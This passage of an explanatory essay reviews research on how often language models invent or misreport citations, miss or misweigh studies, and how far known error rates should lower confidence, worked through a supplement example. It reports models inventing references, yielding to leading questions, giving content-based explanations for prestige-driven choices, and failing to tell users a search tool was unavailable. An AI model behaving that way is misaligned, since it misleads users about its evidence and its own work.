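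Error rates also depend on whether they count claims or whole answers. Aigazine, a news site summarising OpenAI's figures for the older GPT-5.2, reports that about 0.8% of claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. These numbers are second-hand, but we should expect such a gap because a long answer contains many claims and any of them could be wrong.

### Why training and grading reward guessing

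In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace false answers to two stages of a model's development, the first of which is the initial training on a large body of text. They compare producing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. If a model can't tell a certain kind of false statement from a fact, it will sometimes produce false statements of that kind.

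Papers on supplements follow recognisable patterns, so a language model can learn what their titles look like and which journals publish them. But no pattern determines which five people wrote a particular paper. A model that hasn't retained their names can still fill in the reference with five plausible ones.

The second stage is grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points. A guess with probability *p* of being right would average 2*p* − 1, so guessing would beat declining only when *p* is above 50%. The main AA-Omniscience index deducts a point for wrong answers in this way. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change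 the scoring of the existing tests that dominate leaderboards, because adding a few more tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

Grading may not be the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that developers also train models on human ratings, and raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a mathematical argument by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. If the argument is right, better grading could make hallucinations rarer but couldn't eliminate them.

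Kalai and colleagues convincingly explain why a model guesses when it lacks a fact. Their account explains less well why a model misreports a paper it has been given, since the text contains the fact.

### References to works that do not exist

In 2023, Walters and Wilder published a study of invented and inaccurate citations in ChatGPT's output. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in experiments from 2023 to 2025, the share of citations that were invented ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%. Models have improved since then, and many can now search the web, but without search they still often invent references.

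Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked the models, which had no web search, to supply it with its authors and an identifier. They then looked for every title in four bibliographic indexes.

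Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a work that could not be found. That average includes small models and models from 2023. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The very small Ministral 3B invented 98.4% of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 invented a reference in only 10.2% of its responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were invented. Its refusals show that a model can admit when it doesn't know, although 24 of the 26 models declined less than 3% of the time.

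Two features of the test may have raised these rates. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers removed was invented, so there may have been no obvious real paper to supply. The prompt also demanded a full reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) criticises earlier studies for always asking for citations, because such studies can't show how often models invent citations unprompted. Topaz and colleagues found that the models hardly ever reproduced the invented references already in print, so the models seem to have made up new ones instead of recalling those.

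Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten systems with web search cited in answers to 100 research questions. They counted an address as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this standard, between 3.0% and 13.3% of addresses were invented, depending on the system.

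Deep research agents, which search in several steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with simpler search. But the comparison included only two agents. Google's invented 13.3% and supplied nearly three quarters of all the agents' addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the simpler systems had. The comparison is therefore better evidence of a problem with Google's agent than with agents in general.

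An invented address also doesn't always mean an invented study, because a model can give a wrong address for a real paper. Rao and colleagues describe their estimates as conservative, but the archive is incomplete, and a real page it never saved would count as invented once it went offline.

They then gave three models a tool that checks whether links work. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify 10 to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

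Invented references have also reached published papers, where a model with search may find them. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Because some real references also fail to match an index, they measured how much the unmatched share had risen since before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in the journal archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for the social sciences and law. If the trend held through December, these four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

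Those rates are far lower than the ones from direct tests, because people chose or checked most of the references in these papers. But once an invented reference gets into a manuscript, reviewers rarely remove it. Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. These were about 1% of the accepted papers, and three to five experts had reviewed each one. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports about 300 papers with invented citations at computational linguistics conferences.

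A model can cite a nonexistent study that it didn't invent. If it copies a trial from the reference list of a review of supplements, it may be repeating an error that another model made and human reviewers missed.

### Real works with wrong details

Topaz and colleagues also checked the details of references that named a real paper and gave an identifier leading to it. The journal was correct in 97.1% of these references and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. Usually the model had given the correct first author and invented the others, which is roughly what we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' explanation.

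A model that is good at naming real papers isn't necessarily good at describing them:

| Model | Responses that named a real paper with a working identifier | Author list right, among those references | Responses with every checked detail right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

In another 12.0% of all responses, the title belonged to a real paper but no identifier in the response led to it. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart, but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. A reader who only clicked the link might conclude that the study doesn't exist, even though searching for its title would find it.

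Topaz and colleagues suggest taking the whole bibliographic record from a database. A model that retrieves only the title and fills in the rest itself can still invent the co-authors.

### Real works that do not support the claim

A reference can be accurate in every detail and still not support the sentence that cites it. A working link shows only that the source exists. Neither Topaz and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues tested whether sources supported the claims they were cited for. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health information, distinguishes whether a source exists from whether it supports the specific claim and whether it suits the user's purpose.

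The same article describes SourceCheckup, a 2025 project by Wu and colleagues that tested whether cited sources supported the medical statements in models' answers. Some answers with valid links were not fully supported, even when the model had retrieved its sources. This is the most relevant finding for the supplement, because it concerns medical claims and covers models with retrieval. But an answer with nine supported statements and one unsupported statement doesn't count as fully supported, so the share of answers that aren't fully supported would overstate how often a single claim lacks support.

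Unsurprisingly, this problem persists when models use search. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a common kind of retrieval system that divides documents into short chunks, finds the ones that seem relevant and gives them to the model, which writes an answer from them. According to the paper, this can improve medical answers, but false statements remain.

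Retrieval makes invention less likely because the model can copy a title and address from a real record. But the model still writes the claim, so it can misreport a source even when the citation is real and the link works. It might write "the supplement halves the risk" from its training and attach the nearest paper in its search results. It might merge the findings of two trials and cite only one. Or it might receive an excerpt that reports a benefit in older women and never see the page that reports no benefit overall. Summaries that extend a finding beyond the people in the study are a related problem, which belongs with errors in weighing evidence.

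A search tool can also fail without the reader finding out, so an answer from a model that has one may still come entirely from memory. In its tests of Astra, OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally need a search, made the search tool unavailable and counted how often the final answer didn't mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran the test without its usual instructions against such behaviour, so these omissions may be rarer in actual use.

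### What each error does to the answer about the supplement

If the model invented one of the six positive trials to support "yes", it probably gave that trial a title and a result that fit "yes". The trial then looks like independent support but only repeats the answer the model was already likely to give. Thinking harder about the trial can't help, because there is no paper to reread, but searching for it can expose the invention.

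Wrong citation details usually do less harm. If only the co-authors' names are wrong, the trial's results are unchanged. The mistake makes the answer worse if it keeps people from finding the paper, or if the model counts the same trial twice because it is listed under two sets of authors.

Misreporting a real trial can do more damage than inventing one. Suppose a model cites six trials as showing a benefit. If it finds that one was invented and removes it, five positive results remain, with none against them. If it finds instead that one of the six reported no benefit, it has five results in favour and one against, and that one might be the largest. The model can often correct this error by checking its claim against the paper, but it needs the relevant part. Rereading the same misleading chunk would probably produce the same mistake.

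A false background fact, such as the wrong dose, may affect a model's answer without appearing in any citation. The model might dismiss a good trial because it wrongly believes the participants took too little. Checking the six references wouldn't reveal this error, so the model has to look up the dose separately.

### Which rates apply to a current model with search

Many of the most striking figures come from models without search. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of citations in the intensive care of brain conditions, describes its tests without retrieval as a baseline that doesn't represent better-equipped systems. The same limit applies to the figures from Topaz and colleagues. Those figures are still relevant when a model with search adds a reference from memory, or when its search fails.

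| Rate | Was search on? | Where it applies to a current model with search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of the questions that Claude Opus 5 didn't get right: 50% | No | Facts that the model states from memory |
| Invented references from models released in 2026: 35.3% | No | References that it writes from memory |
| Wrong author lists in references to real papers: 48.3% | No | Author lists that it fills in from memory |
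| Invented web addresses: 3.0% to 13.3% | Yes | Its own links, but only roughly, because the test used older models |
| Invented references in papers as of August 2025: 0.21% to 1.91% | Not a test of models | Reference lists in the papers that it reads |

The rates for web addresses come closest to the model's situation, but the ten systems in that comparison include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind current models. Rao and colleagues ran a larger test on GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are newer but still not current. They counted dead links without separating invented addresses from pages that had gone offline. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.4% of the links in answers about healthcare and medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. In healthcare and medicine, the rate was 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the rates vary this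 much by model and subject, a single average would be a poor guide to the supplement question.

A model also shouldn't assume that improvement on one measure carries over to another. Astra probably gets fewer facts wrong than Sol, given its better results on flagged conversations, but those results don't show how often it cites a real trial for a claim the trial doesn't support. That rate matters most for a current model with search, and counting working links can't measure it.

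A model can check for some errors directly instead of relying on a general error rate. If it cites six trials and has found each one in an index and opened the paper, it has almost no reason to doubt that they exist, even though models often invent references. It can also compare each claim with the paper it cites, but a model that misread a trial the first time may misread it again and miss the error.

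## How often do language models select or weigh studies badly?

Even if all six supplement trials exist and the model reports them accurately, it may have missed others or weighed the six badly. Researchers have better data on how often models miss studies than on how often they weigh them badly.

### How a search produces a skewed sample

Suppose someone asks, "What are the benefits of this supplement?" The model will probably include "benefits" in its search, and many search engines favour papers that use the same words as the query. A trial that found no benefit might use "effects" or "outcomes" instead, so it could appear lower in the results even if it is larger and better run.

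A search engine may also rank papers by how often other papers cite them. If researchers cite positive trials more than negative ones, the positive trials will come up first. Some trials are behind paywalls, and others are in languages that an English query doesn't match. The model also has to stop searching at some point, and it may stop once it has found six trials that agree.

Even a perfect search can't find a trial that nobody published. If researchers publish successful trials more readily than failed ones, the literature skews towards positive results, which is called publication bias. Published failures can also look like successes. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) describes a 2010 study by Boutron and colleagues of trials with no statistically significant result on their main outcome. About 60% of the abstracts contained spin, meaning that they overstated the treatment's benefits.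 A model that reads only abstracts could count such a trial as positive.

### How many relevant studies models miss

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested Elicit, an AI research assistant that searches about 126 million papers. In early 2025, they gave its paid version the questions from four published reviews. Elicit found and kept an average of 39.5% of the eligible studies, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. The studies in the original reviews divide up like this:

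| Topic of the review | Elicit kept | Elicit found but rejected | Elicit never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes | 12 | 11 | 27 |
| Drugs used in fertility treatment | 32 | 4 | 12 |
| Breast reconstruction | 12 | 8 | 21 |
| All four | 70 | 34 | 91 |

Paywalls explain only some of the missing studies. Of the 91 studies that Elicit never found, 76 were in the database it searches, and 51 of those were free to read. Paywalls could have mattered more for breast reconstruction, where only 7 of the 21 missing studies were free. Elicit selected three vaping reviews that weren't available in English, so it can find some foreign-language work. The test doesn't show how much of it Elicit misses.

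Early stopping is a more likely explanation for many of the misses. Elicit screens only the 500 papers that seem most relevant from their titles and abstracts. Human reviewers read many irrelevant records to avoid missing studies. For the physical activity review, they screened 4,868 records and included 50. Elicit's lists were much shorter and contained a higher share of eligible studies, including 11 that the reviewers had missed.

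Elicit also rejected about a third of the eligible studies it found. AI-assisted screening usually does better, and *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* reports that it keeps 87.8% to 95.8% of eligible studies. So models may be fairly good at recognising a relevant trial they are given, but much worse at finding one.

In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, ChatGPT's deep research tool found 11 of the 23 relevant articles on a question about dental implants. It took 19 minutes, while the two human reviewers took 13 and 15 hours. Featherstone (2026) reports in *Evaluating automated or artificial intelligence search tools for evidence synthesis* that Canada's Drug Agency compared three highly ranked search tools in 2024 and found their performance inconsistent.

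Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoBench*, gave seven deep research agents the topics of 72 expert surveys about language models and checked how many of the surveys' 3,815 cited papers each agent found. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.92%, and the worst found 3.15%. The best of three more recent agents found 25.14%, an improvement that came mainly from listing more papers. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a question about a supplement, because survey authors cite papers for many reasons and an agent can miss some of them without missing anything important, whereas a reviewer who misses an eligible trial loses part of the evidence.

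*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) found that combining several deep research reports on one question roughly doubled the number of relevant papers covered. A model that searches only once may therefore miss trials that another search would find.

None of the tests on health questions used a current model, but they suggest that a working search tool isn't enough reason to think a model has found most of the relevant trials.

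### Preference for prestigious papers

A model can also favour well-known work when it chooses among the papers it has found. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 250 computer science research questions and had them recommend one of ten papers for each. They then swapped details such as citation counts, journals and authors' publication records between prestigious and obscure papers, without changing the titles or abstracts.

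The swap changed 39.2% of the recommendations. The rates were lower for the three most capable models, at 22.4% for GPT-5.4, 24.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these changes may be random, because the researchers used the models' default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. The models' choice of papers is better evidence of bias. The most prestigious 30% of papers received 52.1% of the recommendations with the true details, but only 32.5% after the swap.

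That result combines all eight models, five of which were small. In another test, the researchers gave a middling paper inflated credentials. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it slightly less often than chance, so the evidence that leading models favor prestigious papers is mixed.

Citation counts may also matter less than people expect. In a pilot with three small models, citation count ranked fourth of five factors in influence, and the journal or conference ranked first. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found that models preferred highly cited papers to less cited ones, but recommended papers with fewer citations than the most important literature in the field. The models also favoured recent papers, and preferred work that developed existing ideas to work that disrupted them.

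Telling a model to ignore prestige only partly works. When Jinadu and colleagues gave their strongest instruction to judge papers by content, the share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell from 31.6% to 7.6%, but the share of recommendations that changed fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%. A model can therefore explain its choice entirely by a paper's content even when the journal's name affected that choice.

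### Leading questions

The wording of a question can affect a model's conclusion even when it doesn't affect which studies the model sees. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the trial abstracts behind published Cochrane reviews. They asked each question in a positive form, such as whether a treatment works, and in a negative form. Another model judged whether each pair of answers agreed about the direction of the evidence.

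When the researchers asked the same positive question twice, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time. When they asked one positive and one negative version, agreement fell to 72.0%. This drop was smaller than the variation already present between answers to the same question. The effect of wording was larger in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view. There, agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%.

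Every model received the same abstracts, so these figures leave out any effect of the wording on which studies a model retrieves. They also don't show whether the positive or the negative question led to more accurate answers.

*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) indicates direction more clearly. Models gave nearly three times as many unsafe answers when a question about cancer treatment included a belief that contradicted the evidence. Longer conversations in this study had fewer unsafe answers, which seems to conflict with Yun and colleagues' result. But an answer can become less consistent without becoming unsafe, so both findings could be right.

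A user who asks, "This supplement prevents the illness, doesn't it?" may influence both which trials the model finds and how it interprets them.

### Summaries that go beyond the study

If a trial found that a supplement reduced infections among 200 women over 70, a model's summary that reads "the supplement reduces infections" would be based on a real trial and have the direction of the result right. But it would omit the limits on who the result applies to.

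Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category without saying how many members it applied to, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- used the present tense for a result
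- recommended an action

The odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. For full medical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. The human summaries weren't significantly more general than the articles.

ChatGPT-4o overgeneralised more often when asked to be accurate. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of the model's summaries when researchers simply asked for a summary and 80 when they told it to avoid inaccuracies. The instruction may have led the model to write in the style of confident factual statements, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

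Across the study's comparisons, the excess of generalised summaries over generalised originals was 69% to 73% for LLaMA 3.3 70B and ranged from slightly below zero to 20% for Claude models. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so neither range is a good estimate for a current model.

These percentages also include generalisations that may be true. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" counts as a generalisation, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader claim was justified. A model should say that a treatment works if ten good trials in different populations support that claim, but not if its only evidence is one trial of 200 older women.

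*Generics in science communication* (2026) found that two leading models interpreted statements such as "the supplement reduces infections" more broadly than scientific experts did. A model might write an overly broad summary because it interpreted the original claim as broader than intended.

### Whether models discount weak studies

To weigh studies well, a model must also trust some less than others. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested this by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o quiz questions with different kinds of evidence. One kind, called "coincidental", gave the correct answer but for a bad reason, such as a guess or a vague memory.

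On science questions, GPT-4o was right 73% of the time without evidence and 88% with coincidental evidence, so it often adopted an answer that came with a poor justification. Its stated confidence barely changed, going from 92.5% to 90.2%. Two other measures of the models' confidence rose slightly. Kim and colleagues conclude that models can't handle unreliable evidence well.

The experiment only partly supports that conclusion. When the evidence is a guess, a model could sensibly use the answer without becoming more confident in it. In a separate test, evidence that seemed more reliable raised the models' stated confidence, which suggests that they took quality into account to some extent. Also, the coincidental evidence always contained the right answer, so trusting it improved the models' scores, whereas a badly run supplement trial might point to the wrong answer.

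Contradictory evidence also didn't seem to lower the models' confidence. When the researchers added sentences that contradicted good evidence, GPT-3.5's stated confidence was 94.5%, compared with 94.3% for the good evidence alone. This was harmless here, because its accuracy didn't fall either. It would matter more if a model stayed just as confident in "yes" when one of its trials found no benefit. The study is only weak evidence about how a current model weighs trials, because Kim and colleagues used two old models, quiz questions and artificial evidence, and didn't compare the results with people's.

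Retracted papers are a simpler test, since a journal has already withdrawn them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web search the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models identified only 12% to 18% of the papers as retracted, even though their training data was recent enough to include the retractions. They rarely called a sound paper retracted.

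A model with search can look up a paper's status, so these rates apply only if it doesn't check. Thelwall's other test points to a harder problem. He asked the same models whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of the articles in every journal, and the three models' rates for healthcare articles ranged from 86% to 99%. A small manual check found that some of the alleged errors were trivial or not errors at all. If a model finds serious faults in nearly every study, its criticism doesn't help it decide which trials to trust.

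Language models may do better with more specific questions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that AI can match experts at extracting evidence and appraising studies in research on microbes and cancer. Its questions were about particular features of a study, such as whether the sample was large enough to support the conclusions. Answering such questions is easier than looking for any possible error, and closer to what a graded review requires.

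A model might also pick up information about the quality of evidence without using it properly in its answer. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that researchers could recover the strength of evidence for a medical claim from a model's internal activity, but not from the grade the model gave.

### Why a skewed sample is hard to notice

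A search can expose an invented trial, but a missing trial leaves nothing in the model's list to check.

Agreement among the studies can even make the problem harder to see. Suppose there are 15 trials of the supplement, of which 6 found a benefit and 9 didn't. Compare two searches that both find about 40% of the trials on average:

- The first has a 40% chance of finding each trial, whatever its result.
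- The second has a 90% chance of finding each positive trial and a 10% chance of finding each of the others.

If the searches return each trial independently of the others, the first search will return exactly the six positive trials about once in 24,000 attempts, and the second about once in five. The model gets the same six papers either way, and nothing in them shows which kind of search it used.

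This is also why the low recall figures don't show how misleading a sample is. Lau and Golder measured how many eligible studies Elicit missed, but to tell whether its selection was skewed, we would also need to know whether the missing studies had different results. A random 40% of trials leaves out a lot of information but usually includes some that disagree, so a search that finds 80% could be more misleading if it misses the largest trials that found no effect.

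The model can look for missing trials by searching for "no effect", checking a trial registry or reading a review's reference list. Unlike rereading the original six studies, these checks can find studies the model missed.

### Which way the errors lean

Some of these errors favour positive findings. Publication bias hides failed trials, and spin makes some published failures look successful. A query about benefits may add to the effect by favouring papers that claim them.

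A leading question would push a model towards the answer the user seems to believe, which is "yes" if they are enthusiastic about the supplement and "no" if they suspect it is useless. Overgeneralisation favours broader claims, but those can be negative too. A model might turn "the supplement didn't reduce infections in this trial" into "the supplement doesn't work".

Favouring famous journals could bias a model towards or against finding an effect, depending on the literature. It could lead the model to a large, careful trial that found no effect, or to a striking early result that later trials failed to repeat. Jinadu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which is more common, and the papers it used were all in computer science.

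A model's selection of studies is probably more suspect when it answers "yes" about the supplement than when it answers "no". Graded reviews can also suffer from publication bias, but reviewers have to consider it when they rate the evidence. A model that has found six positive trials may not check whether others went unpublished.

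## How far should known error rates lower a model's confidence?

Suppose a model is 90% confident that the supplement works, but its record of errors should lower that confidence. The right level might be 85%, 70% or well below 50%. Several philosophers have proposed rules for how large the drop should be, based on treating one's own judgments like an instrument's readings. Calibrationism is the view that people should match their confidence to how reliable they expect to be.

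### Three rules

Roger White's Calibration Rule is the simplest version. When someone draws a conclusion *q* from some evidence, her confidence in it, written P(*q*), should equal the reliability she would have expected of herself beforehand:

P(*q*) = expected reliability about *q*

Reliability here means a person's tendency to reach the truth in the given conditions. People rarely know exactly how reliable they are, so the rule sets confidence to the average of the possible figures, weighted by how likely each one is. If a model thinks its accuracy on such questions is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, it should be 70% confident in its answer.

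Sliwa and Horowitz object to this rule with an example in *Respecting All The Evidence*. Anton, an anaesthetist, studies complicated evidence about whether a patient needs dose A or dose B, and correctly concludes that it strongly supports B. Then Sam, the cafeteria chef, confesses to putting reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's food, and says that doctors who have eaten them choose the right dose only 60% of the time. Sam is mistaken, because the mushrooms were ordinary, but neither of them knows that. Anton's colleague Ana has looked at the same evidence and wrongly concluded that it supports A, and she gets the same warning.

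Under White's rule, Anton should be 60% confident in B, Ana should be 60% confident in A, and both are then fully rational. Sliwa and Horowitz think this can't be right, since Ana misread the evidence and Anton didn't. They add a case with no warning, in which someone with an excellent record sees evidence that makes a claim 80% likely, misjudges evidence for the first time in her life, and ends up 80% confident that the claim is false. She expected to be 80% reliable, so her answer satisfies White's rule.

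Their alternative, Evidential Calibration, ties the number to the answer that the evidence really favours:

If the evidence favours *q* over not-*q*, then P(*q*) = expected reliability of one's educated guess that *q*

An educated guess is the answer a person would give if she had to choose. Under this rule, both doctors should be 60% confident in B. When someone has no doubts about her own judgment, the rule gives the ordinary result. For example, if rain follows certain weather data 75% of the time, and a forecaster is sure she has read the data correctly, she should be 75% confident of rain.

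The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Ana can't follow this rule. She thinks the evidence favours A, and Sam's warning gives her no way to discover that the evidence favours B. A model that has misread its six trials couldn't follow the rule either, for the same reason.

Sherrilyn Roush's rule, which she calls Cal, starts instead from the confidence a person actually has:

P(*q* | P(*q*) = *x* and PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*

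The vertical bar means "given that", and PR is an objective probability, not someone's confidence. In words, if you are confident in a claim to degree *x*, and the objective probability of the claim given that confidence is *y*, then your confidence should be *y*. If a model is right 70% of the time when it is 90% confident in its answers to such questions, it should lower its confidence in those answers to 70%.

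Roush derives Cal from David Lewis's Principal Principle, which links confidence to chance (Ch):

P(*q* | Ch(*q*) = *y*) = *y*

If you know that a bent coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, you should be 70% confident that it will. Roush extends the principle from chance to other objective probabilities. For the model, the argument goes like this:

1. The model's confidence that the supplement works is 0.9.
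2. When its confidence in a claim like this is 0.9, the objective probability that the claim is true is 0.7.
3. So the objective probability that the supplement works is 0.7.
4. By the Principal Principle, the model's confidence should be 0.7.

Step 3 is the weakest. Someone who has glimpsed the coin after it landed shouldn't stay at 70%, because she has information about this toss that the 70% chance doesn't reflect. If the model has information that one of the trials behind this answer is far larger than those behind most of its 90% answers, 0.7 may be wrong here too. Following Cal works well only when the record comes from answers that resemble this one in the ways that matter, given the model's information.

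Ana could follow Cal, but she would still favour the wrong dose. That error seems acceptable in exchange for a rule that people can use while still uncertain.

Evidence still matters under Cal, because it affects the model's initial confidence and the correction can depend on that confidence. For example, a model might be right 70% of the time when it is 90% confident, and 65% of the time when it is 60% confident. Under Cal, it should lower 90% to 70% but raise 60% to 65%. Psychologists find that people's records also vary in this way, with overconfidence common at high levels of confidence. Cal suits models unusually well if someone tests them, because a developer can put thousands of questions to the same model, while no person can answer enough questions of a particular kind in a lifetime to be certain of her own record.

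Roush's *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (2017) extends the rule to people who are unsure how reliable they are. If the model assigns a 50% chance to the 70% record applying to it, and a 50% chance to its 90%-confidence answers being right 90% of the time, its confidence in such an answer should be the weighted average, 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8.

### Why the discount goes towards the base rate

A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case, such as the share of supplements that prevent the illness people take them for. *The Fallacy of Calibrationism* (Isaacs, 2021) argues that calibrationism relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring the base rate.

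Suppose that 20 out of 100 supplements work, and that a model, asked whether each one works, answers correctly for 70% of those that do and 70% of those that don't. It answers "yes" for 14 of the 20 that work and for 24 of the 80 that don't, so only 14 of its 38 "yes" answers are right, or 37%. Of its 62 "no" answers, 56 are right, or 90%. If the model knew only that it was right 70% of the time overall, and so was 70% confident in every answer, it would be far too confident in "yes" and not confident enough in "no".

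The mistake is easiest to see in a model that answers yes-or-no questions at random. If a supplement has a 20% probability of working, a random "yes" doesn't change that, so a model that learns its answer was random should go back to 20%. A careless use of White's rule would put it at 50% instead, because random answers are right half the time. Similarly, if Aisha loses all trust in her calculation, she should go to 50% only if she had no idea, before reading her gauges, whether she had enough fuel.

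Doubt about its own judgment can make a model more confident in its answer. If a model is 60% confident that a supplement doesn't work, but 80% of similar supplements don't work, then trusting its own reading of the evidence less should raise its confidence towards 80%.

Isaacs's objection to White's rule fails if "reliability" means the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and Sliwa and Horowitz suggest a reading of that kind. Cal uses such a share from the start. But the share depends on the questions in the test that produced it. If the same model takes a test in which 50 of 100 supplements work, it will say "yes" to 35 of the 50 that work and 15 of the 50 that don't, so 70% of its "yes" answers will be right. Among real supplements the figure is 37%, although the model is just as good at telling which ones work. The drop from 90% to 70% is therefore correct only if treatments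 worked about as often in the test as they do among supplements like this one.

### Six positive reports

Cal corrects a finished answer. A model can instead work out how its possible errors affect each piece of evidence, which makes the source of the doubt clearer. For the supplement, suppose for illustration that 20% of similar supplements work, that a trial report comes out positive with probability 0.6 if the supplement works and 0.3 if it doesn't, and that one report's result doesn't affect another's.

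The odds that the supplement works are the probability that it works divided by the probability that it doesn't, and they start at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A positive report is twice as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't, so each one doubles the odds. Six positive reports multiply the odds by 2⁶ = 64, which gives 16. If the reports contain no errors, the model should therefore be 16/17, or about 94%, confident that the supplement works.

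Now give each report its own 20% chance of being positive whatever the truth. The model might have invented a trial that fits its answer, or misreported one. The probability of a positive report becomes:

- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 if the supplement works
- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 if it doesn't

Each report now multiplies the odds by 0.68 / 0.44, or about 1.55. Six reports together multiply them by about 13.6, giving odds of 3.4 to 1 and a confidence of about 77%.

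Finally, suppose that the errors aren't separate. There is a 20% chance that a single retrieval fault makes all six reports positive, perhaps because the search engine returns only trials that claim a benefit. Otherwise the reports are as informative as they were at the start. The probability of getting six positive reports is:

- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6⁶ = 0.237 if the supplement works
- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁶ = 0.201 if it doesn't

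These are nearly equal, so the six reports together multiply the odds by only 1.18. The odds become about 0.30, so the model should be about 23% confident, only slightly more than before it read them.

| Errors in the reports | Chance of six positives if the supplement works | Chance of six positives if it doesn't | Confidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0.07% | 94% |
| Each report has its own 20% chance of an error | 9.9% | 0.7% | 77% |
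| One shared fault has a 20% chance of affecting all six | 23.7% | 20.1% | 23% |

In each of the last two rows, any given report has a 20% chance of being worthless. But separate errors would spoil all six reports only about once in 15,600 lists, while the shared fault spoils all six whenever it occurs. Without a fault, even a supplement that works would produce six positives out of six less than 5% of the time. A model that sees six positives should therefore assign a probability of about 96% to the fault having occurred.

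This makes even an unlikely shared fault important. If its probability were 1% instead of 20%, the model's confidence would still be only 57%, which is lower than if each report had a separate 20% chance of error.

A disappointing trial can also raise the model's confidence that the supplement works. If five reports were positive and one found no benefit, the fault couldn't have occurred, because it would have made all six positive. The odds would then be 0.25 × 2⁵ × (0.4 / 0.7), or about 4.6, and the model should be 82% confident. In practice, a skewed search usually lets some negative trials through, so finding one should raise confidence somewhat less.

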